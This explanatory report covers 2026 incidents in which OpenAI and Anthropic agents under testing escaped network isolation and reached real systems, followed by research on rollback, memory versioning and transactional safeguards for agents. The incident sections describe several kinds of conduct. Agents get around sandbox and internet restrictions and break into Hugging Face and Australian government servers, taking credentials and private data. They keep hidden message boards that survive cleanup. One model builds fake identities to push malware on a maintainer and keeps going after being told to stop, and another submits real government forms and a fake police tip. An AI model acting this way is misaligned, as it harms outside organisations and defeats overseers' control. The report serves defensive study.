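The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws. OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet and, in most cases, apart from one another. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that agents stuck on very hard questions got around both restrictions and went looking for answers elsewhere. Most of them already had the answer the test required. They kept going because they had read that the test also checked how a model found its answer, but OpenAI's version didn't check that, so the break-in gained them nothing.

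The agents first entered Hugging Face's live systems on July 11. They ran code on 41 of its servers, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. OpenAI says they obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for several internal services, including the company's messaging system. Agents running a second OpenAI model copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset on the same site.

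Hugging Face did most of the cleanup, and for the first week it didn't know whose agents it was dealing with. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* recounts that the company cut off the agents' access on July 13 and brought in outside forensic specialists. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police and disclosed it publicly on July 16. OpenAI named itself as the source five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

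Hugging Face also had to work out what the agents had done over a weekend. It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Reviewing them at one minute each would take one person 283 hours, or about seven weeks of full-time work. Software can do much of the sorting, but somebody still has to decide which servers and credentials are safe to use again.

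Hugging Face could repair most of the damage to its own systems by rebuilding its servers and replacing the credentials. But anyone who had downloaded the public dataset could keep a copy of the private test data. Test questions also lose some of their value once they are public, since later models may learn the answers in training.

### A clean server and the same agents

OpenAI had already cleaned up after these agents once. In May, agents in training began using an internal software package server as a message board, where they left notes and could pick up what others had found. In early July their activity overloaded the server, and OpenAI's security team rebuilt it and removed the credentials the agents had exposed. The rebuild also erased the message board, whose purpose the people in charge didn't yet understand.

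OpenAI had restored the server to a good state, but the same models went back to work on it with the same unsolved questions. By July 8, the agents had set up a new board on the rebuilt server. The attack on Hugging Face started three days later.

The notes are persistent state that an operator can easily overlook. When OpenAI ended one agent's run, the agent's notes stayed on the server, and agents that started later could read them and continue its work. Stopping an agent therefore doesn't stop its work if other agents can find its notes. OpenAI had missed several warning signs by then, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One of its teams had noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May.

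### The Australian Medicare portal

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself within days. The Australian government learned of one only when OpenAI told it, almost three months later.

On June 18, an agent running an unreleased OpenAI model in training broke into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It retrieved internal files and credentials, read statistics that weren't public, and wrote files of its own, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI agent hacks another Australian government system*. OpenAI found out on August 11 and told the government on September 10, in a five-paragraph message to a public email address.

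Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public two weeks later and called the delay unacceptable. He said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems hadn't detected the agent (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that agents had accessed patient records. On September 29 it apologised and acknowledged that it should have told the government sooner (Smalley and Greig, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, 2026).

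A late warning can make a change harder to undo. Suppose the portal's operators keep backups for 60 days and want to restore it to its state before the break-in. On August 11, when OpenAI found out, their oldest backup would have been from June 12, six days before the agent wrote its files. By September 10, the oldest would have been from July 12, and every backup would have contained the agent's files. The operators would then have to find and remove the files one by one, and could not be certain they had found them all.

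The government can replace the credentials, but it can't take back the files and statistics that the agent retrieved. OpenAI can delete its copies, which makes this better than an ordinary data theft, where the victim usually doesn't know who has the data. But the government would have to trust OpenAI to delete them, and OpenAI may need to keep some as evidence during the investigation.

OpenAI's agents also accessed the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and two state agencies. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called those interactions "entirely normal", but the Australian broadcaster ABC later reported that hundreds of agents had spent almost a week trying to get at the institute's data. In October, ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) covered another case, involving unpublished fire statistics held by the New South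 Wales parks service. This time OpenAI told the national cybersecurity agency two days after learning of the problem, but it believes the access took place in June.

### Anthropic's tests on real organisations

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations, which it hasn't named, during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left them connected, according to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*.

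Some effects of such a test could spread beyond the organisation the agent enters. Suppose an agent puts a malicious package in a public software library and ten companies install it. Removing the package prevents further installations, but the code has already run at the ten companies, and each has to find out what it did.

In a separate test that summer, AISI told Anthropic's model Mythos 5 to break into a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, the model created fake identities to pressure a real person who maintained a GitHub project into accepting malware. In a review published on October 23 and summarised in Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Anthropic found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began", even after telling the model that it was dealing with real developers. Operators cannot rely on instructions to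 stop such an agent and have to cut its connection instead. The maintainer can reject the code and block the accounts, but may reasonably be more suspicious of the next stranger who offers to help.

Other agents sent forms to public authorities. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was making up practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages, told the Philadelphia police that it might have information about an unsolved murder. It claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to detectives. Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 visa applications to the US State Department, which didn't process them because they were incomplete, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*.

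Some of these cases resemble a problem Google's engineers had warned about, in which test traffic causes real charges on a billing system. In one test, an unreleased Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. Several times, when the practice copy failed to open or the model closed it by accident, the model went to the government's real website and submitted the real form. Leaving the dangerous step out of a test, as engineers can do with a billing system, may not stop a model with a web browser from finding it.

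A canary release would not have limited most of this harm, because the agents caused it in training or testing, before any release. Companies that develop agents may therefore need to protect outsiders from the start of training.

### How long the owners waited

An owner can't replace a stolen credential or check a backup until it knows that something has happened. The delays varied widely:

| Affected organisation | Agents acted | Developer noticed | Developer told the owner or authorities | Days from act to notice |
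|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 19–20 | By July 21 | About 10 |
| Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | August 11 | September 10 | 84 |
| New South Wales parks service | June, OpenAI believes | September 29 | October 1 | At least 93 |
| Philadelphia police | July 18 | Late September | Week of October 5 | About 80 |

In the last three cases, most of the delay came before the developer noticed anything. The Medicare portal was the only case in which a developer took as long as a month to pass on what it knew. A rule requiring companies to report within two days would have cut the total delay in that case to 56 days, but it would have made little difference to the parks service. To shorten the rest of the delay, developers have to monitor their agents as they work.

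Searching the records afterwards is slow. OpenAI is reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026), and has said the work could take months. A single computer reading one gigabyte per second would need 19 months to read it all once. By the end of September the company had notified more than 100 organisations. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, although many may turn out to be trivial.

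In some smaller cases, agents used public wiki pages as message boards, leaving other people to clean them up. ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* reports that OpenAI disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms, and one in which an agent published a secret access key, which, unlike the images, can be replaced.

Sometimes nobody can establish which company's agent was responsible for an attack. The research lab Transluce found apparently failed attempts to break into the website of Library and Archives Canada in May and June. They resembled attempts by OpenAI's agents, but Transluce couldn't confidently attribute them. The Canadian government saw no sign that anyone had got in. If such an attempt had succeeded, the library would not have known which developer to ask about what the agent took.

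### What the developers changed

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. It delayed its largest training runs, tightened the isolation of its test systems, and put more computing power into monitoring what its models write while they reason. In September it delayed the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over concerns about unauthorised behaviour. Anthropic stopped the automated testing process that had produced the murder tip, restricted some kinds of internet access during testing, and said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

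These measures may well prevent a repetition, but they don't reverse what the agents had already done. Quarantining the weights is the closest to a rollback. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on July 20, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out, so the quarantine came too late to protect Hugging Face from that attack. The quarantine also covered only one of the two models involved.

OpenAI found that training had rewarded some of the cheating that led to the attack, which may have made the model more inclined to cheat. The one lasting benefit of quarantining the weights is that it takes any such tendency out of use, provided that OpenAI doesn't build other models from the same training run.

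Telling owners about the damage is the measure that helps them most directly, because they can then begin their own repairs. It became an official requirement in the United States on October 9, when Trump administration officials said that AI companies must notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. Shortly before, the Philadelphia police had called their own wait to be notified "unacceptable".

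### Was the damage contained?

The damage was arguably small. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved rather cautiously. His opinion carries weight because he works for the victim. Modal, a cloud company whose customer's application the agents had also used, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) that its own platform was never compromised. One of the Anthropic models in the July cases stopped its attack when it identified its target as a real organisation.

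The known losses are also small compared with those from ordinary data breaches. A 2022 breach at the Australian phone company Optus affected 9.5 million customers, and another at the health insurer Medibank exposed the personal and health data of about 9.7 million. No one has reported anything comparable from an agent's accident. Anthropic described the real-world impact of the cases it disclosed on October 9 as "minimal". That seems fair for one of them, a murder tip that went into a spam folder.

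But the developers deserve only part of the credit for that. The police's spam filter stopped the tip, and missing details stopped the visa applications. A more convincing tip with a contact name might have led detectives to pursue an innocent person, and no later correction could have undone a night in custody. The agents at Hugging Face were looking for answers to a test and had little use for anything else they found. Agents with the same access and a different task might have deleted or sold what they found.

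Much of the evidence also comes from the companies responsible. OpenAI's finding about patient records depends on how complete its own logs are. Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had changed another company's internal systems during a test, but it hasn't named the company or explained the changes, so outsiders can't judge whether anyone reversed them. The totals are still rising. On September 25, OpenAI said it had notified dozens of organisations, and it soon raised that to more than 100, counting only notices sent through September 26.

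## Restoring an agent to an earlier checkpoint, 2025 to 2026

The owners in those incidents had to repair their data, but an operator may also want to undo changes to the agent itself. Many tools for building agents save checkpoints and offer a "rewind" or "resume" command that returns the agent to one after a crash or mistake. This can save hours of work, but it restores only some of the places where the agent's history is stored.

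### Five places where the past persists

Suppose an agent pays invoices for a small company. After a morning's work, it has left traces in five places:

- the conversation, which contains the user's instructions, the agent's replies and the results of its tool calls
- files and running programs on the computer where the agent works, such as a spreadsheet it has edited
- long-term memory, meaning notes that the agent saves for later conversations, such as the day a supplier likes to be paid
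- a cache on the server that runs the model, which keeps calculations for text the model has already processed so that the server needn't repeat them
- the outside world, where suppliers have received payments and emails

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined what 12 agent tools save and tested five of them. According to its documentation, LangGraph, a framework for building agents, saves the conversation, intermediate results and the list of steps still to run. When an operator returns to an earlier checkpoint, LangGraph restores all of this and runs the later steps again, including their tool calls. It doesn't restore the agent's files. The five tools compare as follows:

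| Tool | Conversation and progress | Files | Running programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | No | No |
| CrewAI | Yes | No | No |
| Hermes | Only the latest exchange | Project files up to 10 MB each | No |
| Cline | If the user chooses | If the user chooses | No |
| E2B | Only if stored in the same sandbox | Yes | Yes |

None of them restores the outside world.

Restoring only part of an agent's state can mislead the agent. Suppose a coding agent fixes a bug and then runs tests, which pass. If the user restores the files from before the fix but keeps the conversation, as Cline allows, the conversation still records that the tests passed. The agent may then publish the faulty version without testing it again.

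Wu and colleagues ran 347 recorded tasks on each of the five tools and restored one randomly chosen checkpoint per run. In 67% of the 1,735 runs, the checkpoint omitted part of the agent's internal state that mattered to the task. In 28%, the parts it contained contradicted one another. All the contradictions occurred in Hermes and Cline, which handle files and conversation separately. E2B showed neither problem. The researchers counted a part as mattering if changing it could alter the task's outcome, so the percentages measure how often a restored agent was at risk, and actual harm would be less frequent.

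Operators can easily overlook the server's cache. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite an experiment on seven families of open-weight models in which a user cancelled part of an agent's work. The software stopped sending the cancelled text to the model, but the server still held calculations based on it. In 25 of 63 cases, those calculations changed a decision that the cancelled text should no longer have affected. Rebuilding the cache solved the problem every time. The problem arises only on servers that keep a session's cache after a cancellation, and companies that rent a model from a commercial provider may not be able to see whether their server does. Shah and Kathrotia suggest that these companies resend the text with a changed opening so that the server can't reuse the old calculations.

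### A payment made twice

In March 2026, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, described how a restored agent can repeat a payment:

1. A user asks an agent to send Bob $500, and the framework saves a checkpoint.
2. The agent makes up a unique reference for the transfer, and the bank pays Bob.
3. The agent asks another service to confirm the receipt, gets a malformed reply and crashes.
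4. The framework restores the checkpoint, in which the conversation contains no trace of the payment.
5. The agent requests the transfer again with a new reference. The bank has never seen that reference, so it pays Bob another $500.

The reference is an idempotency key, which normally prevents a repeated payment. But the language model wrote it after the checkpoint, so the restoration erased it, and nothing made the model produce the same string again. Making the model always choose the most likely next word doesn't reliably help, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change its output. Other parts of the request may vary too. If the agent writes "invoice 12" the first time and "March invoice" the second, a bank that compared the descriptions would also miss the repeat.

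Developers can have ordinary code, rather than the model, generate the idempotency key. If the code derived the key from the invoice number, both payment attempts would carry the same key and the bank would pay once. This works only if the task has a stable number to derive the key from and the receiving service checks keys, and many services don't.

Zheng and colleagues tested the case with a simulated bank. They ran Claude Code with Qwen3-32B instead of a Claude model and placed the checkpoint just before the payment. All ten trials with a restoration produced a duplicate payment, and none of the ten without a restoration did. The failure may not happen every time, since a true rate of 74% would still produce ten duplicates in ten trials about 5% of the time. But the comparison shows that the restoration caused the duplicates. How often this happens in real use depends on how often an agent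 crashes between a payment and the next checkpoint, which the experiment didn't measure.

Bug reports suggest that crashes and restarts also cause repeated actions in real use. In the forums and bug trackers of 12 agent frameworks, Zheng and colleagues found complaints about tool calls that ran twice or whose effects remained after an undo. In CrewAI, for example, emails were sent more than once. None of the 12 frameworks guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once, and Google's documentation for its Agent Development Kit (ADK) warns that a rewind can't undo external side effects. A restored agent may also hold a single-use approval that it has already used, so the service that accepts approvals needs its own record of which ones have been used.

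### Saving before or after the action

Moving the checkpoint closer to the payment doesn't solve the problem. If the agent pays first and saves afterwards, a crash in between leaves a payment with no record, and the restored agent pays again. If it saves first and pays afterwards, a crash in between leaves a record of a payment that never happened, and the restored agent skips it.

Wu and colleagues tested both orders, acting before saving and saving before acting, on 96 tasks that involved payments, messages, or creating and changing online resources. They deliberately interrupted each task between the two steps. Recovery went wrong in 90 tasks when the agent acted first and in 93 when it saved first. Users should not expect rates this high, because every interruption came at the worst possible moment. The results show that the frameworks had almost no way of finding out whether the action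 had taken place.

The numbers on deferred operations in Gray's databases made it possible to check whether an operation had already been performed. An agent needs something similar from the service it calls, or a log of its actions that isn't erased when the agent is restored to a checkpoint.

Zheng and colleagues propose such a log. Their system, also called ACRFence, would sit between the agent and its tools and record every action that can't be undone. After a restoration, a second language model would compare each new request with the log. If the request meant the same as an earlier one, the system would return the earlier reply instead of repeating the action. If it meant something different, such as a payment to another person, the system would block it until someone confirmed that the agent was starting a new line of work.

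They haven't built and tested this system, so its error rate is unknown. The comparison could miss a repeated payment or mistake a new payment for a repeat. If Bob had sent two invoices for $500 and the agent had paid only the first before the crash, the second model might take the next payment for a repeat. Bob would then be $500 short, although the agent would have received confirmation of the payment. Keeping the invoice number in the log would make this mistake less likely.

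### Why older weights inherit newer notes

An operator who distrusts a new model can return to the older weights, but this usually doesn't restore the agent's earlier long-term memory. Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026) point out in *ChronoMem* that agents typically store this memory as text or database records, which changing the model doesn't alter.

Suppose the company with the invoice agent switches to a newer model on Monday. The newer model misreads an email and saves a note that a supplier allows 60 days for payment, when the limit is 30. On Friday the company returns to the older model because of other mistakes. The older model might have read the email correctly, but it now reads the note instead and pays the supplier a month late. Unless the software recorded which model wrote the note, the wrong note looks the same as any other in memory.

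If every note carries the name of the model that wrote it, the company can delete the ones from that week. But many memory systems also combine notes into summaries. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep information between conversations, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) found that deleting a note usually leaves the summaries derived from it intact. The company would have to rebuild those summaries from the remaining notes, if it still has them.

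Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which facts changed over time. Once earlier facts had reversed, agents that only added notes to their memory did worse than agents with no memory, while agents that revoked the contradicted notes stayed accurate.

### Version history for memory

Su and colleagues built ChronoMem, released in July 2026, to give an agent's memory a version history. Each time the agent saves something, ChronoMem stores a complete copy of the memory with a short description of what changed, and moves a pointer to the new copy, which is the only one the agent reads. To roll back, ChronoMem loads an earlier copy, moves the pointer to it and discards the later versions.

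Complete copies make restoring fast but take up space. If each note takes up 1 KB, 1,000 notes take up 1 MB, but saving a complete copy after each note takes up about 500 MB in total unless the software compresses the copies.

ChronoMem lets a user ask for a rollback in ordinary words, such as "go back to before I mentioned the Paris trip". It searches the descriptions of all versions separately by matching words and by similar meaning, then merges the two rankings. Another model reorders the best candidates and picks one. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of long, multi-session conversations, this found exactly the right version for 20.5% of requests, compared with 12.0% without the reordering. On a second benchmark, MemoryAgentBench, the paper reports 39.4% in its text but 33.4% in its results table.

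Su and colleagues then asked questions that the agent should answer as if it had never heard anything after the chosen point. They tried three small language models and compared ChronoMem with methods that left the later information in place:

| Method | LoCoMo, answer score | MemoryAgentBench, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ChronoMem | 31–39% | 45–55% |
| Search for relevant old notes | 19–29% | 31–36% |
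| Show the whole history and ask the model to ignore the later part | 14–21% | 15–25% |
| Only tell the model to roll back | 1–3% | 0–1% |

In the two lower rows, telling a model to disregard information it already had worked poorly. Removing the information from memory worked better, but the small models still often answered wrongly.

ChronoMem often has trouble identifying which version to restore. On LoCoMo, requests in ordinary words led to the wrong version about four times in five, and only 31% of choices were within two versions of the right one. Because ChronoMem discards everything after the version it restores, a vague request could delete notes that the user wanted to keep. Brown and Patterson's e-mail store avoided this by letting an operator who had rewound too far go forward again. Real requests may be easier than those in the test, which could not mention dates or version numbers.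 An operator can also name a version directly instead of describing it.

For the invoice company, that would mean restoring the last version from before Monday. This would remove the wrong payment terms, but also every correct note from that week. Google's Vertex AI, a commercial service, can return a single note to an earlier wording, but someone has to know which note is wrong.

ChronoMem's tests used the same model before and after each rollback, so they don't show how an older model would handle notes written by a newer one. The system also doesn't try to undo anything outside the agent's memory. If an agent paid a supplier late because its memory held the wrong payment terms, restoring the correct terms won't remove the late fee.

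### Rollback in 27 of 435 works

Ding and colleagues sorted 435 works, mostly research on language-model agents and their memory, by what each does with stored information. They found that 269 deal with retrieving it and 200 with writing it, but only 66 with forgetting it and 27 with rolling it back.

The 27 works, about 6%, cover three different abilities. Some revert internal state, such as a stored fact. Some compensate for the finished steps of a half-completed workflow, as a saga does. Others reverse external effects, such as a payment that has already gone through. Ding and colleagues don't count the three separately, but they say the last is even rarer, so considerably fewer than 27 works could help someone whose agent has paid the wrong person.

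The survey covers research and is presented as a map of the field rather than a complete census. It can't show what share of commercial products have an undo function. One reason for the imbalance may be that common tests of agents don't reward recovery. τ-bench, for example, checks whether an agent took the right action, but not whether anyone could have traced and reversed a wrong one.

Ding and colleagues recommend linking every action to the notes that led to it. Suppose the invoice agent made 300 payments that week and the wrong note affected four of them. With the links, the company could list those four as soon as it found the note, instead of having somebody check all 300. The links don't reverse anything, but the company can use them to identify which suppliers to contact. An agent has to record them as it acts, because the company can't reliably reconstruct them afterwards.

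### Keeping the lessons of a failed attempt

An agent that is restored completely loses its record of what went wrong and may repeat the mistake. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) proposed restoring the environment and the conversation while keeping a few notes outside the checkpoint.

In this method, a language model reviews the agent's progress periodically, or when the agent reports that it is stuck. If the review finds that the attempt is failing, the system looks for the latest checkpoint from before the obstacle arose, to keep as much good work as possible. Before restoring it, the system records what the agent learned about the environment, how far it got, and why the attempt failed.

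Yu and colleagues tested the parts separately on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, using the model DeepSeek-V3:

| Method | Tasks completed | Average steps per task |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the environment and keep notes | 76.75% | 42.4 |
| Keep notes without restoring | 70.48% | 36.5 |
| Restore without keeping notes | 69.37% | 46.7 |

An ordinary agent completed 67.89% with neither part. Each part alone added less than three percentage points, and both together added almost nine.

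That gain depends on when the reviews happen. When the researchers kept both parts but replaced the flexible review schedule with a fixed one, the agent completed only 69.00% of tasks, slightly fewer than with notes alone. Across three models and three benchmarks, the full method still had the highest success rate in eight of nine comparisons. The exception was Qwen3.8-27B on GAIA, a test of general assistants, where the method completed 50.66% of tasks, against 52.63% for Reflexion, which keeps notes between attempts but doesn't restore the state at a chosen point. Yu and colleagues think the limit of 24 steps per task left too few steps to benefit from a second attempt.

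The notes can also mislead the agent by describing a state that no longer exists. Suppose an agent in a simulated house takes a key from a drawer, opens the wrong door and then returns to a checkpoint from before it found the key. A note that the key was in the drawer is still useful, but a note that the agent has the key is now false, and an agent that relies on it will go to a locked door without the key. Yu and colleagues therefore leave the agent's current situation out of the notes and treat anything that depended on an undone action as something to check again.

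Wording whose meaning depends on the circumstances causes similar trouble. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 such expressions in their recorded runs, including "now" 222 times and "current state" 178 times. If an agent notes that the price is €80 "now" and reads the note after being restored the next day, it may pay or quote the wrong amount. Including the date and time in the note prevents the confusion, but the agent still has to look up the new price.

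In ScienceWorld, restoring the agent also restores the whole environment, so a note about the abandoned attempt's results is usually out of date. But restoring the agent does not reverse the $500 transfer to Bob, so a note with the amount and the bank's reference would still be correct. The agent needs that note most, and a framework that discarded every claim about the current state would discard it too.

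The framework therefore has to keep or discard each note depending on whether the rollback also reversed what the note describes. This can be hard to tell from the tool the agent used. Restoring the checkpoint may undo an edit to a spreadsheet on the agent's own computer, but it won't undo the same edit to a spreadsheet shared online, and colleagues may already have used the new figures.

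## Holding back an agent's effects until they are approved, 2024 to 2026

Restoring an agent can't reverse a payment it has already made. For cash machines, Gray proposed holding such actions back until the rest of the work was safe. By 2026, several research groups had built systems that do this for agents. An earlier proposal, from April 2024, instead let the agent act first.

### Acting first and checking afterwards

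In *GoEx*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that people should often check what an agent has done instead of approving each step in advance. At the time, people usually read a model's code or proposed action before running it, which is slow because code is hard to understand. The result is often easier to judge. Patil and colleagues accept that this isn't always so, since someone who needs an audit report, for example, may care more about how the auditors worked.

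Checking afterwards is safe only if the user can reverse a bad result, so Patil and colleagues' prototype, also called GoEx, keeps a table that pairs actions with the calls that undo them. If an action has no entry, GoEx asks the language model to write an undo call and then records whether it worked. They admit that this "gives no guarantees", but they are willing to let the model be wrong once for each kind of action. Developers who need more certainty can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the actions in it.

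For databases, GoEx can leave a transaction open until the user accepts the result. Rejecting the result then restores the data exactly, but the open transaction may keep other users waiting. GoEx can also make the change at once and, if necessary, undo it with a command the model wrote. It tests that command on a small invented database, but the model writes the test database too, so a wrong assumption about the data could appear in both.

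GoEx can undo fewer actions on services that belong to someone else. It can save a copy of an email before the agent deletes it, but it can't bring back a sent email. For actions it can't undo, it limits the agent's access. A user might forgive an agent for sending a pizza to the wrong address but not want it to have access to their bank account. The prototype therefore hands over only the credentials for services mentioned in the user's request.

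Neither safeguard helps with the paper's opening example, in which a user asks an assistant to email their boss and it sends a sensitive email to someone else. The task requires permission to send email, and nobody can recall the message. GoEx counts deleting a Slack message as an undo, but deleting it doesn't help if a colleague has already read it. The paper describes a design and doesn't measure how often its undo calls work.

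### Sagas for agents

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applied the saga to agents. In its example, a group of agents books a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne for at most $5,000, reserving two flights, two hotels and a train one after another. If a booking fails, the system cancels the earlier ones, as in any saga, and then revises the plan.

Language models tend to lose track of details in long conversations. SagaLLM therefore stores booking numbers, cancellation deadlines and the links between bookings outside the conversation, where the cancellation step can find them. Separate agents check the results, because models are poor at finding their own mistakes.

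The experiments tested planning but did not test cancellation. In one, four models had to plan how to get a family to a Thanksgiving dinner on time after a relative's flight ran three hours late. Claude 3.7's revised plan left the turkey in the oven with nobody at home, although the instructions required someone to stay. This is good evidence that an agent's plans need an outside check.

### Atomix: a holiday booking step by step

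Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, combined cancellation with Gray's rule. In their example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, and then emails the customer a confirmation. Atomix sits between the agent and its tools. Each tool has an adapter, a short piece of code that tells Atomix what a call would affect and whether anyone could undo it. The booking then runs as follows:

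1. The agent makes the three reservations. Atomix passes these requests on at once, because it can cancel them later, and the agent receives the companies' real confirmations.
2. The agent sends the email. Atomix holds it back and gives the agent an artificial reply saying that the email is in a queue.
3. Once every call has returned, the software that runs the agent closes the transaction, so that nothing more can join it.
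4. Atomix checks whether earlier work on the same bookings has finished, and waits if it hasn't.
5. If all is well, the transaction commits. Atomix sends the email and treats the reservations as final.

If the flight reservation fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the email, so the customer never hears about a trip that doesn't exist.

Atomix decides what to do with each call from the class that its adapter assigns:

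| Class | Example | When it takes effect | If the task fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, sometimes at a cost | Hotel reservation | At once | Atomix cancels it |
| Bufferable | Change to data in the computer's memory | At commit | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible | Email or bank transfer | At commit | Atomix discards it |

An optional fourth class covers payment services that recognise idempotency keys. Atomix lets these calls run at once, because it can safely repeat them.

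Under Atomix's commit rule, a closed transaction may take final effect only when all earlier work has finished on everything it read or would change. Suppose one agent is moving a hotel booking to new dates while another, which started later, is preparing to email the guest the dates. The email waits until the move has succeeded or failed. If the dates changed after the second agent read them, Atomix aborts that agent's transaction and lets it retry. An agent working on another guest's booking doesn't have to wait, because Atomix tracks each booking separately.

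### Faults and invalid emails

Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery on retail tasks from τ-bench, using GPT-4.1 and giving each tool call a 30% chance of failing. They counted a task as a clean success only if it left no duplicate effects or unfinished cancellations. Atomix had clean successes in 17 of 30 tasks (57%). Six alternatives, including a saga without the other parts of Atomix, had clean success rates between 0% and 7%.

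Restoring a checkpoint and replaying the work did almost as well, completing 16 of 30 tasks (53%), and the difference could easily be due to chance. The same was true in a run of 114 trials, where Atomix succeeded in 67 and checkpoint replay in 61. Even without faults, Atomix succeeded in only six of ten tasks, so in the 30% test it was probably near the limit of what the model could do. The researchers present the 30% failure rate as a stress test, and real tools should fail much less often.

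Checkpoint replay did much worse in a test with emails. Each method ran 500 cases in which the task failed or stopped for another reason, so the email should not have gone out. Atomix released none of these emails, checkpoint replay released 200, and the saga released 400. Every method delivered all 500 emails in a matching set of valid cases, so Atomix wasn't blocking everything.

Two other methods that hold actions back also released none of the invalid emails. Atomix's advantage over those two is mostly convenience, since a developer writes about 17 lines of code for each tool instead of 30 to 50. The researchers wrote their own versions of the competing methods, so the comparison is weaker evidence about commercial products that use similar ideas.

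### What Atomix takes on trust

Atomix can hold back only the calls that pass through an adapter. If an agent can run a script with its own internet connection, the script can send an email without Atomix handling it.

The adapter must also classify the call correctly. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately misclassified some actions, 17 irreversible effects escaped in 200 trials. In the email test, misclassification released 300 of the 500 invalid messages. Such mistakes are likely in practice, since Waghmare and Sufi's two sets of ratings rarely matched for tools in the middle of the scale.

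Atomix can miss a conflict between two agents if an adapter understates what a call affects, as happened in 66 of 200 trials. Overstating it makes other agents wait unnecessarily, but no effects escape.

Atomix also doesn't check whether an action is sensible. It let through all 22 attempts to commit something that made no sense for the task. It stopped all 22 when the researchers added a check, but a developer has to write that check. If the agent books the wrong week and every call succeeds, the customer receives a confirmation for the wrong week.

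If a task in Atomix includes two irreversible actions, the second may fail after the first has gone through, as with the travel agency's two nonrefundable tickets. If that happens, Atomix records what went out and alerts the operator. Mohammadi and colleagues say that no system at this level can prevent such partial failures without help from the outside services.

### Cordon: checking the whole task

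*Cordon* (Chen, Dong et al., 2026) focuses on cases where every call succeeds but the result is still harmful. For example, an agent investigating an outage might read logs that contain a secret key, summarise them, write a note about the repair, and prepare a Slack message for the engineers on duty. Each step is normal, but if the summary contains the key, sending the message would leak it.

Cordon treats the whole task as one transaction. It makes file changes in a separate copy of the agent's workspace, puts outgoing messages in an outbox, and records which results the agent derived from which earlier ones. Before anything takes effect, it checks all of this against the user's request, the agent's authority and the operator's policy. It can then apply the changes and send the messages, discard everything, or refer a particular message to a person. In the outage example, Cordon can trace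 the Slack message back to the log that contained the key, even if the agent has reworded the text in a way that a filter searching for the key would miss.

Tests of Cordon used 45 workflows that each led to a harmful effect. A plain agent caused the harm in all 45. Checks modelled on existing defences, such as filters on outgoing text or limits on single tools, stopped 14, missed 26, and detected five only afterwards. Cordon stopped all 45. In one workflow, a routine-looking setup command would have changed a file that controls remote logins. In another, a cleanup command stayed inside its permitted folder but would have deleted more files than the policy allowed.

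The perfect score partly reflects the choice of workflows, which covered five kinds of risk that Cordon had rules for. The test shows that checking a whole task catches harms that checks on single steps miss, but it doesn't show how Cordon would handle a harm its rules don't cover. Cordon also can't fully check tools whose effects it can't observe, so it either refuses them or records that they crossed its boundary.

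Cordon did not noticeably hinder ordinary work. On parts of two standard benchmarks, an agent using Cordon completed 90.0% of τ-bench tasks, compared with 87.5% without it, and all the Terminal-Bench tasks either way. Cordon also discarded failed file changes in about four milliseconds, and the agent could then continue correctly in all 15 trials, compared with none after Git's ordinary restore command, which failed because it left new files behind.

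Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, have since built a data analysis agent on similar lines. It keeps the results of each round of work only if they pass a check, and a failed round leaves nothing in the agent's files or memory.

### When the agent needs an answer

Some tasks can't continue while an action is on hold. Suppose an agent has to ask a supplier for a price and place an order if the price is below €500. If the system holds the question until the end of the task, the supplier never sees it, so the agent never gets a price.

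A developer can split the task so that the question goes out in one transaction and the order in another. But the system then has to release the question before it can check the rest of the task. If it later finds that the agent asked the wrong supplier or revealed a confidential budget in the question, it can't take the email back. Atomix leaves the developer to choose where to split a task, and recommends that each transaction cover a phase of the agent's work instead of a single call or a whole long process.

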